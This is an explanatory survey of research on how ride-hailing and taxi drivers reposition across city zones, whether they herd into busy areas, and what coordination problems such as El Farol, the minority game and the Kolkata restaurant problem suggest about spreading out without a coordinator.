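Afèche and colleagues calculate that more control could raise a platform's revenue by 50%, 100% or more, though these figures are upper limits. For requests in the proportions used above, the limit is 43% for adding admission control and a further 25% for then centralising repositioning. If the busy location sends out five times as many passengers as it receives, the limits rise to 150% and 100%.

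One should not expect a gain of 43%. With a fleet of 600, admission control raises the number of passengers served from 350 to 400, or by 14%. A 43% gain would require serving all 500 passengers, which takes at least 880 cars, so a small rise in earnings would have to persuade hundreds more drivers to start work. The 43% limit assumes that such drivers exist and that their other opportunities are only slightly less attractive. It also applies only where rejecting passengers at the quiet location is not profitable.

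The 25% gain from centralised repositioning is easier to reach. In the example, the same 600 cars serve 500 passengers instead of 400. But there is no gain if drivers are so scarce that they are always busy, or so numerous that everyone gets a ride anyway. This matches the example city, where waste appears only at intermediate fleet sizes.

The platform and its drivers are also unlikely to benefit equally. If slightly higher earnings attract many new drivers, the platform's revenue can grow a lot while each driver earns little more than before. If few new drivers join, existing drivers get more of the benefit.

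### The wild goose chase

So far we have assumed that a car in the right place picks up its passenger immediately. In reality it must first drive to the passenger, and when idle cars are scarce, the closest one may be far away. During that drive the car can't take other requests, so idle cars become even scarcer and the next pick-up takes even longer. Researchers call this vicious circle a wild goose chase.

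The proof that drivers always earn at least half of the best possible profit assumes that additional drivers never raise the profit per driver. This assumption can fail when pick-ups are long, because additional drivers can shorten pick-ups for everyone, letting each driver complete more trips per hour.

*Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) includes pick-ups in a mean-field model, in which each driver responds to the distribution of all drivers. After every trip, a driver chooses whether to look for the next passenger in the same region or drive empty to another. Passengers who wait too long give up. The platform always matches the closest car and passenger, and the average pick-up time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle cars per square kilometre, so four times as many idle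 cars halve the pick-up time.

The model can have several equilibria with the same number of drivers. Take a single region with the sample values that Li and colleagues use: two requests per minute per square kilometre, trips of ten minutes, a speed of 30 km/h, and passengers who will wait one minute for a match on average. With 25 cars per square kilometre and no limit on the pick-up distance, their equations have three solutions:

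| Idle cars per km² | Cars on the way to a pick-up | Cars with a passenger | Average pick-up time | Passengers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.5 minutes | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 20.0 | 2.4 minutes | 100% |
| 0.0 | 6.0 | 19.0 | 3.2 minutes | 95% |

The last row shows the wild goose chase, in which six cars instead of one are on their way to a pick-up and 5% of passengers give up. Li and colleagues report losses of about 5% to 10% for ordinary values like these. They also prove that the loss has no upper limit, but only if passengers have almost no patience and the region is very large, a case they call "primarily theoretical".

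The platform's matching rule causes the chase in this example, not drivers' self-interest, because a single region gives drivers nowhere else to go. But in a city with many regions, each region can have several such states, so the number of possible equilibria multiplies. A driver's best choice of region then depends on which equilibrium the city is in.

One remedy is to refuse matches beyond a certain distance, but a fixed limit may still allow several equilibria, and one that is too strict leaves cars idle while passengers wait just outside it. Li and colleagues therefore propose two limits, one for matching a new passenger to an idle car and another for matching a newly free car to a waiting passenger. They choose the limits that minimise a driver's combined waiting and pick-up time for each rate at which drivers become available.

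The best two limits are equal, so the benefit comes from adjusting the distance according to the supply of drivers. With this adjustment, the time a driver spends on each passenger always rises as more drivers become available. This restores the ordinary effect of competition and leaves a single equilibrium, which may still be inefficient across regions. The example city also has a single equilibrium, apart from shifts of one vehicle, and it leaves ten passengers without a ride.

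Li and colleagues simulated the rule for 24 hours with 200 cars in a region of 10 by 10 kilometres. It served 87.0% of requests, compared with 86.8% for the best fixed limit, 3 kilometres. That difference is too small to mean much, because the results for fixed limits of 3, 3.5 and 4 kilometres (86.8%, 85.3% and 86.4%) vary by more than that, apparently by chance. With a limit of half a kilometre, the platform served only 59.1%, so the practical advantage of the rule is that nobody has to guess the right distance. Because the simulation had only one region, it did not test how the rule affects repositioning.

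### When the cars slow one another down

Every car on the road, with or without a passenger, also slows the others. A driver who heads for a busy district therefore delays other drivers and competes with them for passengers. Gao and colleagues calculate both effects together in their traffic equilibrium model, in which drivers choose their route one road at a time and decide whether to accept each order.

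Gao and colleagues show that a new road can make matters worse, reproducing Braess's paradox from traffic theory for ride-hailing cars. They start with a small network that has two routes from the only place with passengers to the only destination. Then they add a link between the routes that takes no time to drive. Drivers move onto a third route, which combines the link with the most easily congested road from each of the other two. Average speed falls, operating costs rise and drivers' profits drop, although every driver is choosing the best available route.

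Adding cars can also reduce total profit. On a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, profit in the model peaked at about 10,000 vehicles. Beyond that, the share of passengers served levelled off while driving costs kept rising and traffic slowed.

Where drivers crowd depends partly on how far ahead they plan. In another test, Gao and colleagues set equal demand at an airport and in a city centre. Most airport passengers went to suburbs with few requests, while most passengers in the centre stayed there. Drivers who considered only their next fare went to the airport more often than drivers who also considered where that fare would leave them. Drivers can therefore anticipate competitors correctly and still choose badly because they ignore the trip after their next one.

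Leaving out congestion can also distort predictions. When Gao and colleagues simulated a $2 charge for entering a central zone, a model whose drivers anticipated congestion predicted 6% more revenue than one whose drivers ignored it. Drivers who ignore congestion take a detour to avoid the charge, whereas those who expect the detour to fill up are more willing to pay.

These experiments compare equilibria with one another, not with what a central planner could achieve, so they don't measure how much is lost when drivers act in their own interest once traffic is taken into account. Anyone measuring that loss would also have to specify which equilibrium they mean. Gao and colleagues prove that their model always has at least one, but it can have infinitely many. They computed equilibria from three random starting distributions of vehicles and kept the one with the highest profit, so a real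 city could settle into a worse one.

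## Do real drivers crowd into busy areas?

How much crowding harms a real city depends on where its drivers go. Researchers can show from routes alone that drivers move towards demand. To show that a busy zone has more cars than it can use, they also need to know how many people there want a ride. To show that passengers elsewhere lost trips, they need a record of unserved requests, which trip data leave out. Most field studies establish only that drivers move towards demand, which may be what passengers need.

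### Following demand through the day

In data on 5.3 million Uber and Lyft trips in San Francisco, Millard-Ball and colleagues found drivers doing this. Drivers tended to leave dense residential districts in the afternoon and evening but stay there in the morning and at night, when more residents are at home to request rides. The pattern reversed in districts with many jobs. Drivers also tended to leave neighbourhoods with a high proportion of residents of colour, which probably means longer waits there. Differences in income or in the number of restaurants may partly explain this tendency.

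The average search for a passenger lasted 4.1 minutes and covered a kilometre. If drivers had converged on a few districts, many more searches would have ended there than begun there. The map of movements during these searches shows a shift away from the motorways but no other obvious pattern, which is evidence against large numbers of drivers always converging on the same districts. But the map does not separate times of day, so opposite flows in the morning and evening could cancel out.

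These data can't show whether any district had too many cars. Researchers collected them by repeatedly querying Uber's and Lyft's servers for the positions of available cars. A car disappears from the data when its driver accepts a ride request or stops work, and the data don't include unserved requests.

### When the heat map went dark

Drivers may know from experience where demand is, without help from the app. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) isolates the effect of the surge heat map by using a technical failure that hid the map from some drivers in ten large cities while others could still see it. The paper compares how the behaviour of the two groups changed. This method, difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between the groups and for events such as rain that affect both.

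Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. It drew them towards areas with higher surge prices and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. Even at the top of the range, 40% of decisions had other causes, so the drivers were not all following the map to the same place.

The 70% revenue gain is harder to interpret. It compares drivers who had the map with drivers who didn't, so some of it may come from fares that drivers without the map would otherwise have served. It also applies only to surged trips, not to a whole day's income. Lu and colleagues conclude that surge pricing shortens waits and benefits both riders and drivers. That is plausible if the surge areas were short of cars, but they measured drivers' movements and revenue, not whether too many cars arrived.

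Surges may also attract fewer cars than these percentages suggest. Researchers who tracked Uber's cars and prices in Manhattan and San Francisco found that surge prices increased the supply of cars only slightly. Most surges lasted less than five minutes, so a driver coming from further away would usually have arrived too late.

### What drivers say they would do

Between November 2020 and February 2021, 576 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States took part in a survey experiment. Each imagined having just dropped off a passenger and chose between four options: stay nearby, drive to a surge area, drive to an area the app marked as busy but with normal fares, or cruise wherever they liked. The survey varied the surge, the distance, the expected wait and other conditions to measure how much each affected the drivers' choices.

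Drivers preferred higher surges and shorter drives. On average, about 11 cents more in surge was enough to make up for each extra minute of driving. Drivers with less than a year's experience and those most satisfied with the platform were more willing to go where the app directed them. Part-timers, drivers in city centres and those who could park easily were more inclined to stay where they were. These differences make it less likely that all drivers head for the same zone.

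The drivers then chose again with extra information and incentives that apps did not yet offer, including a guaranteed bonus for going to a busy area. They responded to the bonus about 60% more strongly than to surge pricing, which pays only if the driver picks up a passenger while the surge lasts. One would expect this from drivers who know that others may get there first. The survey asked about imagined trips, so it measures drivers' preferences rather than how many cars would turn up.

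### When the trains stop

A railway breakdown gives every taxi driver in the area a reason to head for the same stations. Lee and Xu (2026), in *How matching platforms respond to demand shocks*, studied such breakdowns in Singapore between December 2016 and March 2018. Taxi drivers there can pick people up on the street or accept bookings, which show the pick-up point and destination before the driver commits. Both kinds of trip involve the same company, taxis and fare schedule.

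During a breakdown, booked trips from the affected areas rose by about 26%. Street pick-ups rose by 3%, too little to distinguish from chance. Ride-hailing trips, which Lee and Xu examined in a separate sample, rose by 7%.

News of a breakdown can attract a crowd of taxis to the same fare, but a booking can't, because it sends one driver to one passenger. The small rise in street pick-ups could mean that few taxis went to the stations, that many went and competed for the same people, or that stranded passengers preferred to book. Lee and Xu counted completed trips, which would look much the same in all three cases.

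### Too many drivers at the same hour

The clearest evidence of drivers getting in one another's way comes from China, but it concerns when they work rather than where. A ride-hailing platform introduced surge pricing in Guangzhou on 11 October 2019 and in nearby Shenzhen two months later, so researchers could compare drivers in two similar cities while only one had surge pricing. Their data cover 4.4 million rides by 17,400 drivers. Christopher Tang, one of the researchers, describes the results in the South China Morning Post article *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*

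Guangzhou's drivers shifted their work towards the rush hour, and the number of drivers grew by about 20%. Each driver completed 8% fewer rides and earned 7% less per day than drivers in Shenzhen. They made up for this by working 12% more days per week, but only part-timers had many free days.

| | Share of drivers | Usual working days per week | Change in hours | Change in weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
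| Part-time | 74% | 1.4 | +17% | +21.3% |
| Full-time | 26% | More than 5 | −2% | −7.8% |

Full-timers worked almost as much as before but earned noticeably less, so it would be an exaggeration to say that part-timers drove them out.

Passengers can be better served even when each driver gives fewer rides. Suppose the example city, with its 60 requests at $20 and 30 at $15, grows from 100 vehicles to 120. At equilibrium, all 90 passengers now get a ride instead of 80, yet the average driver completes 6% fewer trips and earns $13.75 instead of $15. Crowding in time, with too many drivers at work in the same hour, can therefore lower drivers' earnings while improving the service. Repositioning can't fix this, because once every passenger has a car, the surplus drivers have nowhere better to go. Crowding in space does leave passengers without rides, and better positioning can reduce the number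 of unserved passengers.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* attributes the lower daily earnings to drivers crowding into areas with surge fares. That may well have happened, but the article compares the number of drivers at peak hours, not their locations within Guangzhou.

Additional drivers can also eliminate the benefit of a permanent fare increase. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found in *Labor Market Equilibration* that when Uber changed its fares, drivers' hourly earnings at first moved in the same direction but returned to their previous level within about eight weeks. This happened mainly because the share of working time that drivers spent carrying passengers changed. After a fare increase, drivers earned more per trip but spent more of their time without passengers.

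Extra drivers are helpful at hours when few people want to drive. Al-Chanati and Iyer (2022), in *What Drives the Efficiency in Ridesharing Markets?*, estimate that surge pricing in Austin, Texas, increased the number of drivers mainly late at night.

### Were New York's taxis in the wrong places?

A passenger can fail to find a taxi for two reasons. One is search friction, where an empty taxi is in the neighbourhood but misses the passenger, perhaps by turning down the next street. The other is misallocation, where the empty taxis are in other neighbourhoods. An app that matches passengers with nearby cars largely solves the first problem but leaves the second unsolved.

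Buchholz (2016), in *Spatial Equilibrium, Search Frictions and Efficient Regulation in the Taxi Industry*, describes how crowded pavements in New York attract taxis, while competition pushes some of them to look elsewhere. Because the city fixes fares, prices can't adjust to balance supply and demand, and empty taxis may queue in some areas while others have almost no service. The trip records don't include empty taxis or people who gave up on finding one, so Buchholz used a model to estimate how many taxis and passengers in each area would have produced the recorded pick-ups. The model assumes that drivers choose their areas well.

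The published version, *Spatial Equilibrium, Search Frictions, and Dynamic Efficiency in the Taxi Industry* (2022), estimates that 53,000 people failed to find a cab each weekday. It values the market at $5.7 million a day, or $27 per trip, which implies about 211,000 trips a day. Roughly one in five people who wanted a taxi therefore didn't get one.

It is harder to tell how many of the 53,000 lost trips were lost because taxis were in the wrong areas. The paper estimates that simple fare changes could add as many as 49,000 trips a day, and that perfectly matching taxis and passengers within each area would add about as many. Search friction therefore probably accounted for much of the loss. But the difference between 53,000 and 49,000 doesn't measure misallocation, because either change would also alter where drivers search, and new fares would alter how many people want a taxi.

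*Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market*, another study of New York's yellow cabs, separates matching friction from the legal limit on the number of taxis. Buchholz points out that the study models when drivers choose to work rather than where they search, so it doesn't isolate misallocation between neighbourhoods either.

### Do taxi drivers anticipate one another?

Buchholz's estimates cannot show whether drivers herd into busy areas, because the model assumes that drivers correctly predict where their competitors will be. *Drivers Learn City-scale Dynamic Equilibrium* (Zhang and Ghanem, 2020) tests whether drivers behave that way, using 870 million New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. At equilibrium, drivers should earn about the same per hour on every street where they search for passengers, just as both zones of the example city pay $15.

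That was approximately true of Manhattan between six and seven on weekday evenings, when most streets had a similar ratio of search time to revenue. The exceptions were streets with very high revenue, which seemed to have too few taxis, and streets with low revenue, which seemed to have too many. This runs against the idea that drivers crowd into the busiest places, but measurement error may partly explain it. Zhang and Ghanem did not know the taxis' routes between trips and assumed the shortest ones, which probably understates the time drivers spend searching near lucrative pick-up points.

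Drivers also seem to learn from experience and respond to competitors. New drivers moved noticeably closer to the typical pattern by their second year, and those who stayed in the job longest matched it best. In August 2013, the city let a new fleet of green taxis pick up passengers on the street outside central Manhattan. That November and December, yellow taxis made a smaller share of their pick-ups in the districts just beyond the boundary than a year earlier, which is consistent with their drivers avoiding the new competition.

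This is good evidence against a lasting herd, in which drivers keep going to places where they earn less. It is weaker evidence against brief herds, because averages over many evenings would hide a crowd that formed on one street on Tuesday and on another on Wednesday. It also does not rule out a wasteful equilibrium, as Zhang and Ghanem acknowledge.

### Rides that never leave the quiet districts

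*Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* comes closer to measuring lost trips by comparing rides into and out of an area, since most people who travel somewhere soon travel back. If 100 people take a Lyft into a district but only 70 take one out, the other 30 probably left some other way, perhaps because the nearest Lyft was too far away or too expensive.

The paper applies this idea to Uber, Lyft and Via rides in New York from July 2017 to December 2019. Each platform had fewer departures per arrival in areas where it dropped off few passengers per square mile. The gap between busy and quiet areas was wider for the smaller platforms. The gap remained after accounting for the borough and whether an area was mainly residential or commercial.

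Drivers crowd into busy areas because the next passenger is likely to be close by, which shortens their unpaid pick-ups. Misjudging one another has little to do with it. When a driver leaves a quiet area, the remaining cars there are even farther apart, which lengthens the other drivers' pick-ups and gives them a reason to leave too. This externality affects small platforms most because their cars are already far apart. The paper estimates that a platform needed about 3.3 to 3.6 million rides a month in New York to avoid the problem, roughly Lyft's size in mid-2018.

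The missing return trips suggest that passengers in quiet districts had worse access to cars, though some of the 30 people in the example may have taken a rival's car. The missing trips also don't prove that cars stood idle in busy districts. Even a platform that controlled every driver would favour dense areas to some extent, because long pick-ups waste its drivers' time too.

### Empty robotaxis

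Human drivers differ in their experience, habits and trust in the app, which helps to spread them out. Robotaxis that run the same software lack this protection and can gather in one place, as empty Waymo cars did on residential streets in Atlanta and Los Angeles in 2026. But a car that parks near an airport between flights may be well placed for the next arrivals, and it keeps no passenger waiting if nobody else wants a ride at that moment. Residents with cameras can't tell whether Waymo was turning passengers away elsewhere at the time, but Waymo could check, because it knows where all its cars are and receives all the requests for them.

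### How to measure crowding directly

With the right records, a platform could count the trips that crowding costs. In the example city's equilibrium, 20 vehicles stand idle in zone A while ten passengers in B go unserved, so better positioning could have saved ten trips. In the herd, with 40 idle vehicles in A and 30 unserved passengers in B, it could have saved 30. To make the same calculation for a real city, one would need the following for every zone, every few minutes:

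- the number of idle cars, and of cars already on their way there
- all requests, including those that passengers cancelled or no driver accepted
- how often people opened the app and left without ordering
- the driving times between zones

A count of lost trips should include people who open the app without ordering, because a long wait or a high fare can put them off. Even this count misses people in badly served districts who have stopped checking the app. A lost trip should count towards crowding only if a spare car could have reached the passenger in time. If the drive takes ten minutes, the car would have had to leave ten minutes earlier, so the calculation must use only what the platform could have known then.

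Surge prices are a poor substitute for these records. Price data from 137 places in 59 urban areas suggest that drivers in several cities create artificial shortages to raise fares. Prices can therefore be high even when plenty of cars are nearby, because their drivers are holding back.

To tell a herd from a wasteful equilibrium, researchers would also need to know what each driver saw in the app and what they would have earned elsewhere. Drivers who leave a busy zone may be better at finding passengers than those who stay, so comparing the two groups isn't enough. A platform could instead randomly vary the share of a city's drivers who see the heat map each day and count how many passengers get a ride. If showing the map to more drivers led to more idle cars in the surge areas and more lost trips elsewhere, the map would be causing the crowding.

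## How well can independent agents spread out without a coordinator?

Economists, physicists and computer scientists have long studied problems like the one drivers face. In these problems, many people or machines choose at the same time among limited places that nobody assigns, and a place loses its value when too many choose it. The best-known examples involve a bar, a city's cheap restaurants, computer servers and roads.

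### The bar that everyone visits or nobody does

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They can't ask each other about their plans, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

A forecast of crowding will be wrong if everybody relies on it. If 100 people want to visit a place only when it isn't crowded, and they all expect 40 visitors, all 100 will go. If they all expect 80, nobody will. More data can't fix this, because people change what they do when they see the forecast. A heat map that leads every driver to the same conclusion has the same problem, as would a language model that they all consulted.

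People do better if they decide at random. If each goes with a probability of 60%, attendance averages 60 and lies between 50 and 70 in about 97 weeks out of 100, though the bar is still slightly too full about half the time. This probability is close to the mixed equilibrium, in which people choose at random and nobody gains by changing their own odds.

The people in Arthur's computer experiments chose by forecasting attendance rather than at random. Each had their own set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted a crowded bar and 60% an uncrowded one, although individuals kept switching rules. Zambrano (2004) later showed mathematically why attendance in the experiments resembles that in the mixed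 equilibria. The people need to differ from one another, but they don't need to be clever. According to *Shedding light on El Farol*, attendance settles around the bar's capacity even with simple automata that do not reason.

The same approach almost eliminates herding in the example city, which has 100 vehicles, 60 requests at $20 in zone A and 30 at $15 in zone B. If each driver independently goes to A with a probability of 65%, they serve about 89 of the 90 passengers on average. But self-interested drivers who choose randomly would still go to A more often than that, because it pays better. At the mixed equilibrium, they go there with a probability of about 80% and serve only about 80 passengers.

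Changing choices between rounds also requires more travel for vehicles than for people deciding about a night out. Someone who stayed home last Thursday can go out this Thursday with no extra travel. If the drivers in the example city chose again at random every round, about 46 of the 100 vehicles would have to cross from one zone to the other each time.

### Better or worse than flipping coins

An average attendance of 60 can hide a lot of waste, since a bar that is packed three weeks out of five and empty the other two has the same average. In 1997, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang developed the bar problem into the minority game, which is useful for studying such swings. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the smaller side win. If 101 players flip coins, the number on one side typically differs from the average by about five.

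Players in the game instead use rules that choose a side based on the recent sequence of winning sides. According to the review *Minority Games* (2008), the size of the swings depends on how many different recent sequences are possible compared with the number of players. When there are few, the swings are larger than with coin-flipping. With more, they become much smaller, and with very many they approach the coin-flipping level again. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* attributes the large swings mostly to crowds of players making the same choice.

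If a thousand drivers remember only which of two zones was better in each of the last three rounds, there are eight possible histories. Many drivers will then react to the same history in the same way. They could do worse than by flipping coins, even though each is trying to learn from experience. This two-zone game is too simple to be used to predict the size of the effect in a city, because its zones are equally good and moving between them takes no time.

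### One meal per restaurant

The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem has many places to choose from, as a city does. It is named after cheap eateries where labourers in Kolkata used to have lunch. In the standard version, there are as many workers as restaurants, and each restaurant serves one meal. If several workers arrive at the same restaurant, it serves one of them at random. The others go hungry because they have no time to walk to another restaurant before returning to work. A driver in a crowded zone is in a similar position if passengers elsewhere will give up before the driver reaches them.

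Suppose 100 workers each choose one of 100 restaurants at random. The chance that a given worker does not choose a given restaurant is 99/100, so the chance that none of them chooses it is (99/100)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For *N* workers and *N* restaurants, this chance is (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, which approaches 1/*e* as *N* grows, where *e* is about 2.718. Random choice therefore fills about 63% of the restaurants (1 − 1/*e*) and feeds the same share of workers.

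Random choice is surprisingly hard to beat. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007), which introduced the problem, found that some simple ways of learning from experience feed fewer people than random choice. *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples. If the restaurants differ in quality and workers choose each one with probability proportional to its quality, they fill 58% of the restaurants. If workers avoid every restaurant that anyone visited the day before, they fill only 46%.

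When all the workers avoid the restaurants that were busy yesterday, they crowd into the ones that were empty. With 46% of the restaurants ruled out, an average of almost two workers compete for each of the remaining 54%. They fill about 84% of these, or 46% of the total, and the next day they all avoid those restaurants instead.

### Leave only if the place was crowded

A gentler rule works much better. If *n* workers came to a restaurant yesterday, each of them returns today with probability 1/*n* and otherwise picks another restaurant at random. Someone who ate alone always returns, while each member of a group of five returns with probability 1/5. On average, one person returns to each restaurant that had visitors, and the rest spread out over other restaurants.

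In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, this rule fills about 80% of the restaurants. The rest stay empty by chance. If two people went to the same restaurant yesterday, there is a one-in-four chance that both leave and a one-in-four chance that both return. Those who leave can also choose a restaurant that already has a visitor.

Martin (2019), in *Extending Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem to Dynamic Matching in Mobility Markets*, simulated the same rule and got only 73.5%. Martin suspects that the higher figure, about 80%, ignores restaurants with three or more visitors. Ghosh and colleagues ignore these restaurants in an approximate formula but not in their simulations, and including them in the formula lowers its estimate only to about 79.5%. Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2023), in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, also got about 80% in new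 simulations with up to 51,200 restaurants. The higher figure is therefore probably right.

The rule reaches this level in fewer than ten rounds, however many restaurants there are. Biswas and colleagues show that a small change can eventually fill every restaurant: a worker who was served yesterday always returns, so a restaurant that has had a visitor is never empty again. But this takes about 2.7 rounds per restaurant, or roughly 2,700 rounds for a thousand restaurants. Towards the end, one hungry worker is looking for one empty restaurant, with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it on each attempt. A city's demand would change long before drivers finished such a search.

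Another advantage of the gentler rule for vehicles is that few of them need to move. Only about a fifth of the workers change restaurants each day, compared with almost all of them under random choice.

### Taking turns

Workers can fill every restaurant much sooner if they agree on a ranking of the restaurants. Ghosh and colleagues describe a rule that requires no communication once everyone knows the ranking. A worker who was served goes to the restaurant one place higher the next day, or to the lowest-ranked one if already at the top, while a worker who was not served returns to the same restaurant.

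Suppose workers A, B and C all start at the best of three restaurants, so only one of them, A, eats. On the second day, A goes to the worst restaurant while B and C return to the best, and A and B eat. On the third day, A moves up to the middle restaurant, B goes to the worst, and C is alone at the best. All three eat, and they continue to rotate from then on. With *N* workers, it takes at most *N* rounds until everyone is served every day.

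The workers must agree on the list and trust one another to follow the rule. Someone who has just eaten at the best restaurant has to go to the worst one next. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted person would find this hard to justify.

*MAD Chairs* (2025) describes a way to take turns without agreeing on a list in advance. The players rank the places by popularity and one another by the debts built up from earlier wins. The player who is owed the most takes the most popular place, the next takes the second most popular, and so on. Anyone who takes a place out of turn adds to their debt and loses priority later. Every player can work out whose turn it is, but needs a record of who went where and who won.

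Self-employed drivers don't have such a record of one another's moves and earnings, and the group changes whenever someone starts or stops work. The list of places would also have to change with demand, so a zone might appear 60 times at one hour and 20 at another. A platform could keep the record and the list up to date, but it would then have most of what it needs to assign the vehicles itself.

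### From restaurants to taxis

Martin adapted the restaurant problem to taxis and ride-hailing. In the most detailed version, 1,000 drivers look for 1,000 customers in 200 districts, an average of five customers per district. A driver who loses a customer to someone else can serve another in the same district, but can't reach a different district in time. Half of a trip's value to a driver depends on the fare, which is the same for every driver, and half on the distance to the customer, which differs between drivers.

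The table shows the share of workers or drivers who succeed under each rule. In the restaurant problem, everyone agrees on which restaurant is best.

| Rule | Restaurants | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the place you value most | 0.1% | 30.6% |
| Go only where there was room last time | 46% | 49.7% |
| Choose at random | 63% | 83.0% |
| Leave with a higher probability if the place was crowded | 74% to 80% | 93.8% |

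Random choice works better for vehicles mainly because each district has several customers, so chance differences partly even out. If five drivers are expected in a district with five customers, four or six may come, but rarely none. The share of trips lost to these mismatches falls as districts get larger, although drivers must then travel further within each one.

The 83% figure also depends on drivers knowing where demand is. Each driver picks a random customer and drives to that customer's district, so a district with ten customers attracts twice as many drivers as one with five. If drivers instead picked a district at random, with equal chances for each, they would serve only about 75% of customers.

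Drivers who each go to the place they value most do worse the more they agree on which place that is. When Martin made the value of a trip purely personal, this rule served 83% of customers, the same share as random choice, and drivers earned more because they got trips that suited them. Real drivers start from different places, so driving costs spread them out somewhat. But a rare, very lucrative trip attracts drivers from everywhere. The review *Stochastic Learning in Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2022) reports that a modest amount of randomness achieved about 80% efficiency in related work on vehicles for hire.

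The rule of leaving crowded places did best for both customers and drivers. Under this rule, a driver stays in a district if it had enough customers for everyone. If it had too few, such as five customers for eight drivers, each driver stays with a probability of 5/8. Only about 6% of drivers change districts each round. Drivers earned an average of 47% of the value of the best possible trip, compared with 24% when they all went to the place they valued most.

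In the example city, this can break up a herd in one round. If all 100 vehicles are in A, where there are 60 requests, each leaves for B with a probability of 40%. About 40 vehicles go, and the fleet serves an average of 88 of the 90 passengers in the next round. If every driver went to B, they would serve only 30. Drivers need to know only how many vehicles and requests there were in their own zone.

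But drivers may have good reason to break the rule. When the city is at its best split, with 70 vehicles in A and 30 in B, a driver in B can earn more by moving to A, although the rule is to stay. Martin notes a similar temptation in the restaurant problem. If everyone else chooses at random, a worker who always goes to the best restaurant is still served 63% of the time and gets twice as much value as the others on average. A platform can program its own robotaxis to follow the rule, but it can't count on self-employed drivers to do so.

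Martin also lists ways real cities differ from the model. Airports and stations concentrate demand far more than the model's randomly filled districts do. The cost of reaching a district depends on where the last trip ended, and drivers become free at different times. A driver who finds a passenger ends up in another part of the city, whereas a successful worker in Kolkata can return to the same restaurant. The 94% is therefore best read as evidence that the rule beats the others under the same conditions, not as a forecast for a real city.

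### Old reports and two random servers

Computer systems face a similar problem when they assign jobs to servers. Sending each job to the server with the shortest queue works well if the system knows the current queues, but reports take time to arrive. Between reports, every new job goes to the server last reported as least busy. Dahlin describes the resulting "herd effect", in which machines that seem underused quickly become overloaded.

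Suppose there are 100 servers, and 90 jobs arrive between one report and the next. If one server was idle at the last report, all 90 jobs join its queue. By the next report it is the busiest, and the next jobs all go to a different one.

In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher analysed this problem for systems in which jobs arrive at random and each joins a queue based only on outdated queue lengths. To simplify the mathematics, he let the number of servers grow without limit, so that chance differences average out and equations can describe the share of servers with each queue length. Always choosing the server with the shortest reported queue performed poorly, even when reports arrived continuously but with a delay. Picking two servers at random and using the one with the shorter reported queue worked better. According to the paper, this small amount of randomness gives performance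 comparable to that with perfect information.

Sending each job to the less busy of two randomly picked servers limits crowding. With 100 servers, any one of them is among the two picked for only 2% of jobs. Even if it always appears idle, it receives on average at most 1.8 of the 90 jobs, compared with 0.9 if each job went to a random server.

Mitzenmacher showed in related work that two choices are also much better than one when the reports are up to date. A job that checks two servers and joins the shorter queue ends up in a long queue only if both are long. If half the servers have at least three jobs, the second choice cuts the chance of joining one of them from 1/2 to 1/4. Fewer long queues then form, so the next job is even less likely to find two of them. The next table shows the effect for a large system in which servers are busy 90% of the time.

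| Jobs at a server | Share of servers when checking one | Share of servers when checking two |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 90% | 90% |
| At least 2 | 81% | 73% |
| At least 3 | 73% | 48% |
| At least 4 | 66% | 21% |
| At least 5 | 59% | 4% |

If jobs check one server, each share is 0.9 times the one above it. If they check two, each share is 0.9 times the square of the one above it, so long queues become rare very quickly. A job spends an average of 10 times its processing time in the system if it checks one server, but only 2.6 times if it checks two.

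The age at which a report becomes harmful depends on how quickly conditions change. In the experiments of *Network Load Balancing Methods* (2017), choosing the shortest queue was already worse than choosing at random when reports were updated every four seconds. *PSP* (2026) describes herding in fast data-centre networks, where the information is only microseconds old. Even with current information, several dispatchers acting independently may all send their jobs to the same shortest queue. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) finds that inaccurate information can improve performance in this situation by making the choices more random.

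Mitzenmacher's models also cover jobs that take time to reach a server, as vehicles take time to reach a zone. But a platform can't simply tell each driver to compare two random zones. The example city has only two zones, so every driver would compare the same pair and go to A. In a city with 100 zones, the rule would limit each zone to about 2% of the moving vehicles, too few for an airport that needs 20%. The platform could correct for this by picking busy zones more often, but it would also have to favour nearby zones, since two random ones could both be on the other side of the city. Passengers who wait too long in a neglected zone also give up, whereas a job sent to a busy server stays in the queue until it is done.

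### When everyone follows the same route advice

Navigation apps already give similar advice to millions of drivers. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who followed an app's route from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The routes came from real services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The other drivers took the fastest route with small random deviations, to reflect their imperfect knowledge.

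When few drivers followed the app, they slightly increased the number of roads in use, because their routes differed from those of the other drivers. Once more than about 25% to 50% of drivers followed it, depending on the city and service, traffic began to concentrate on fewer roads. When everyone followed it, the number of roads in use was lower than with no app users by 12% to 14% in Florence, 10% to 14% in Rome and 4% to 7% in Milan.

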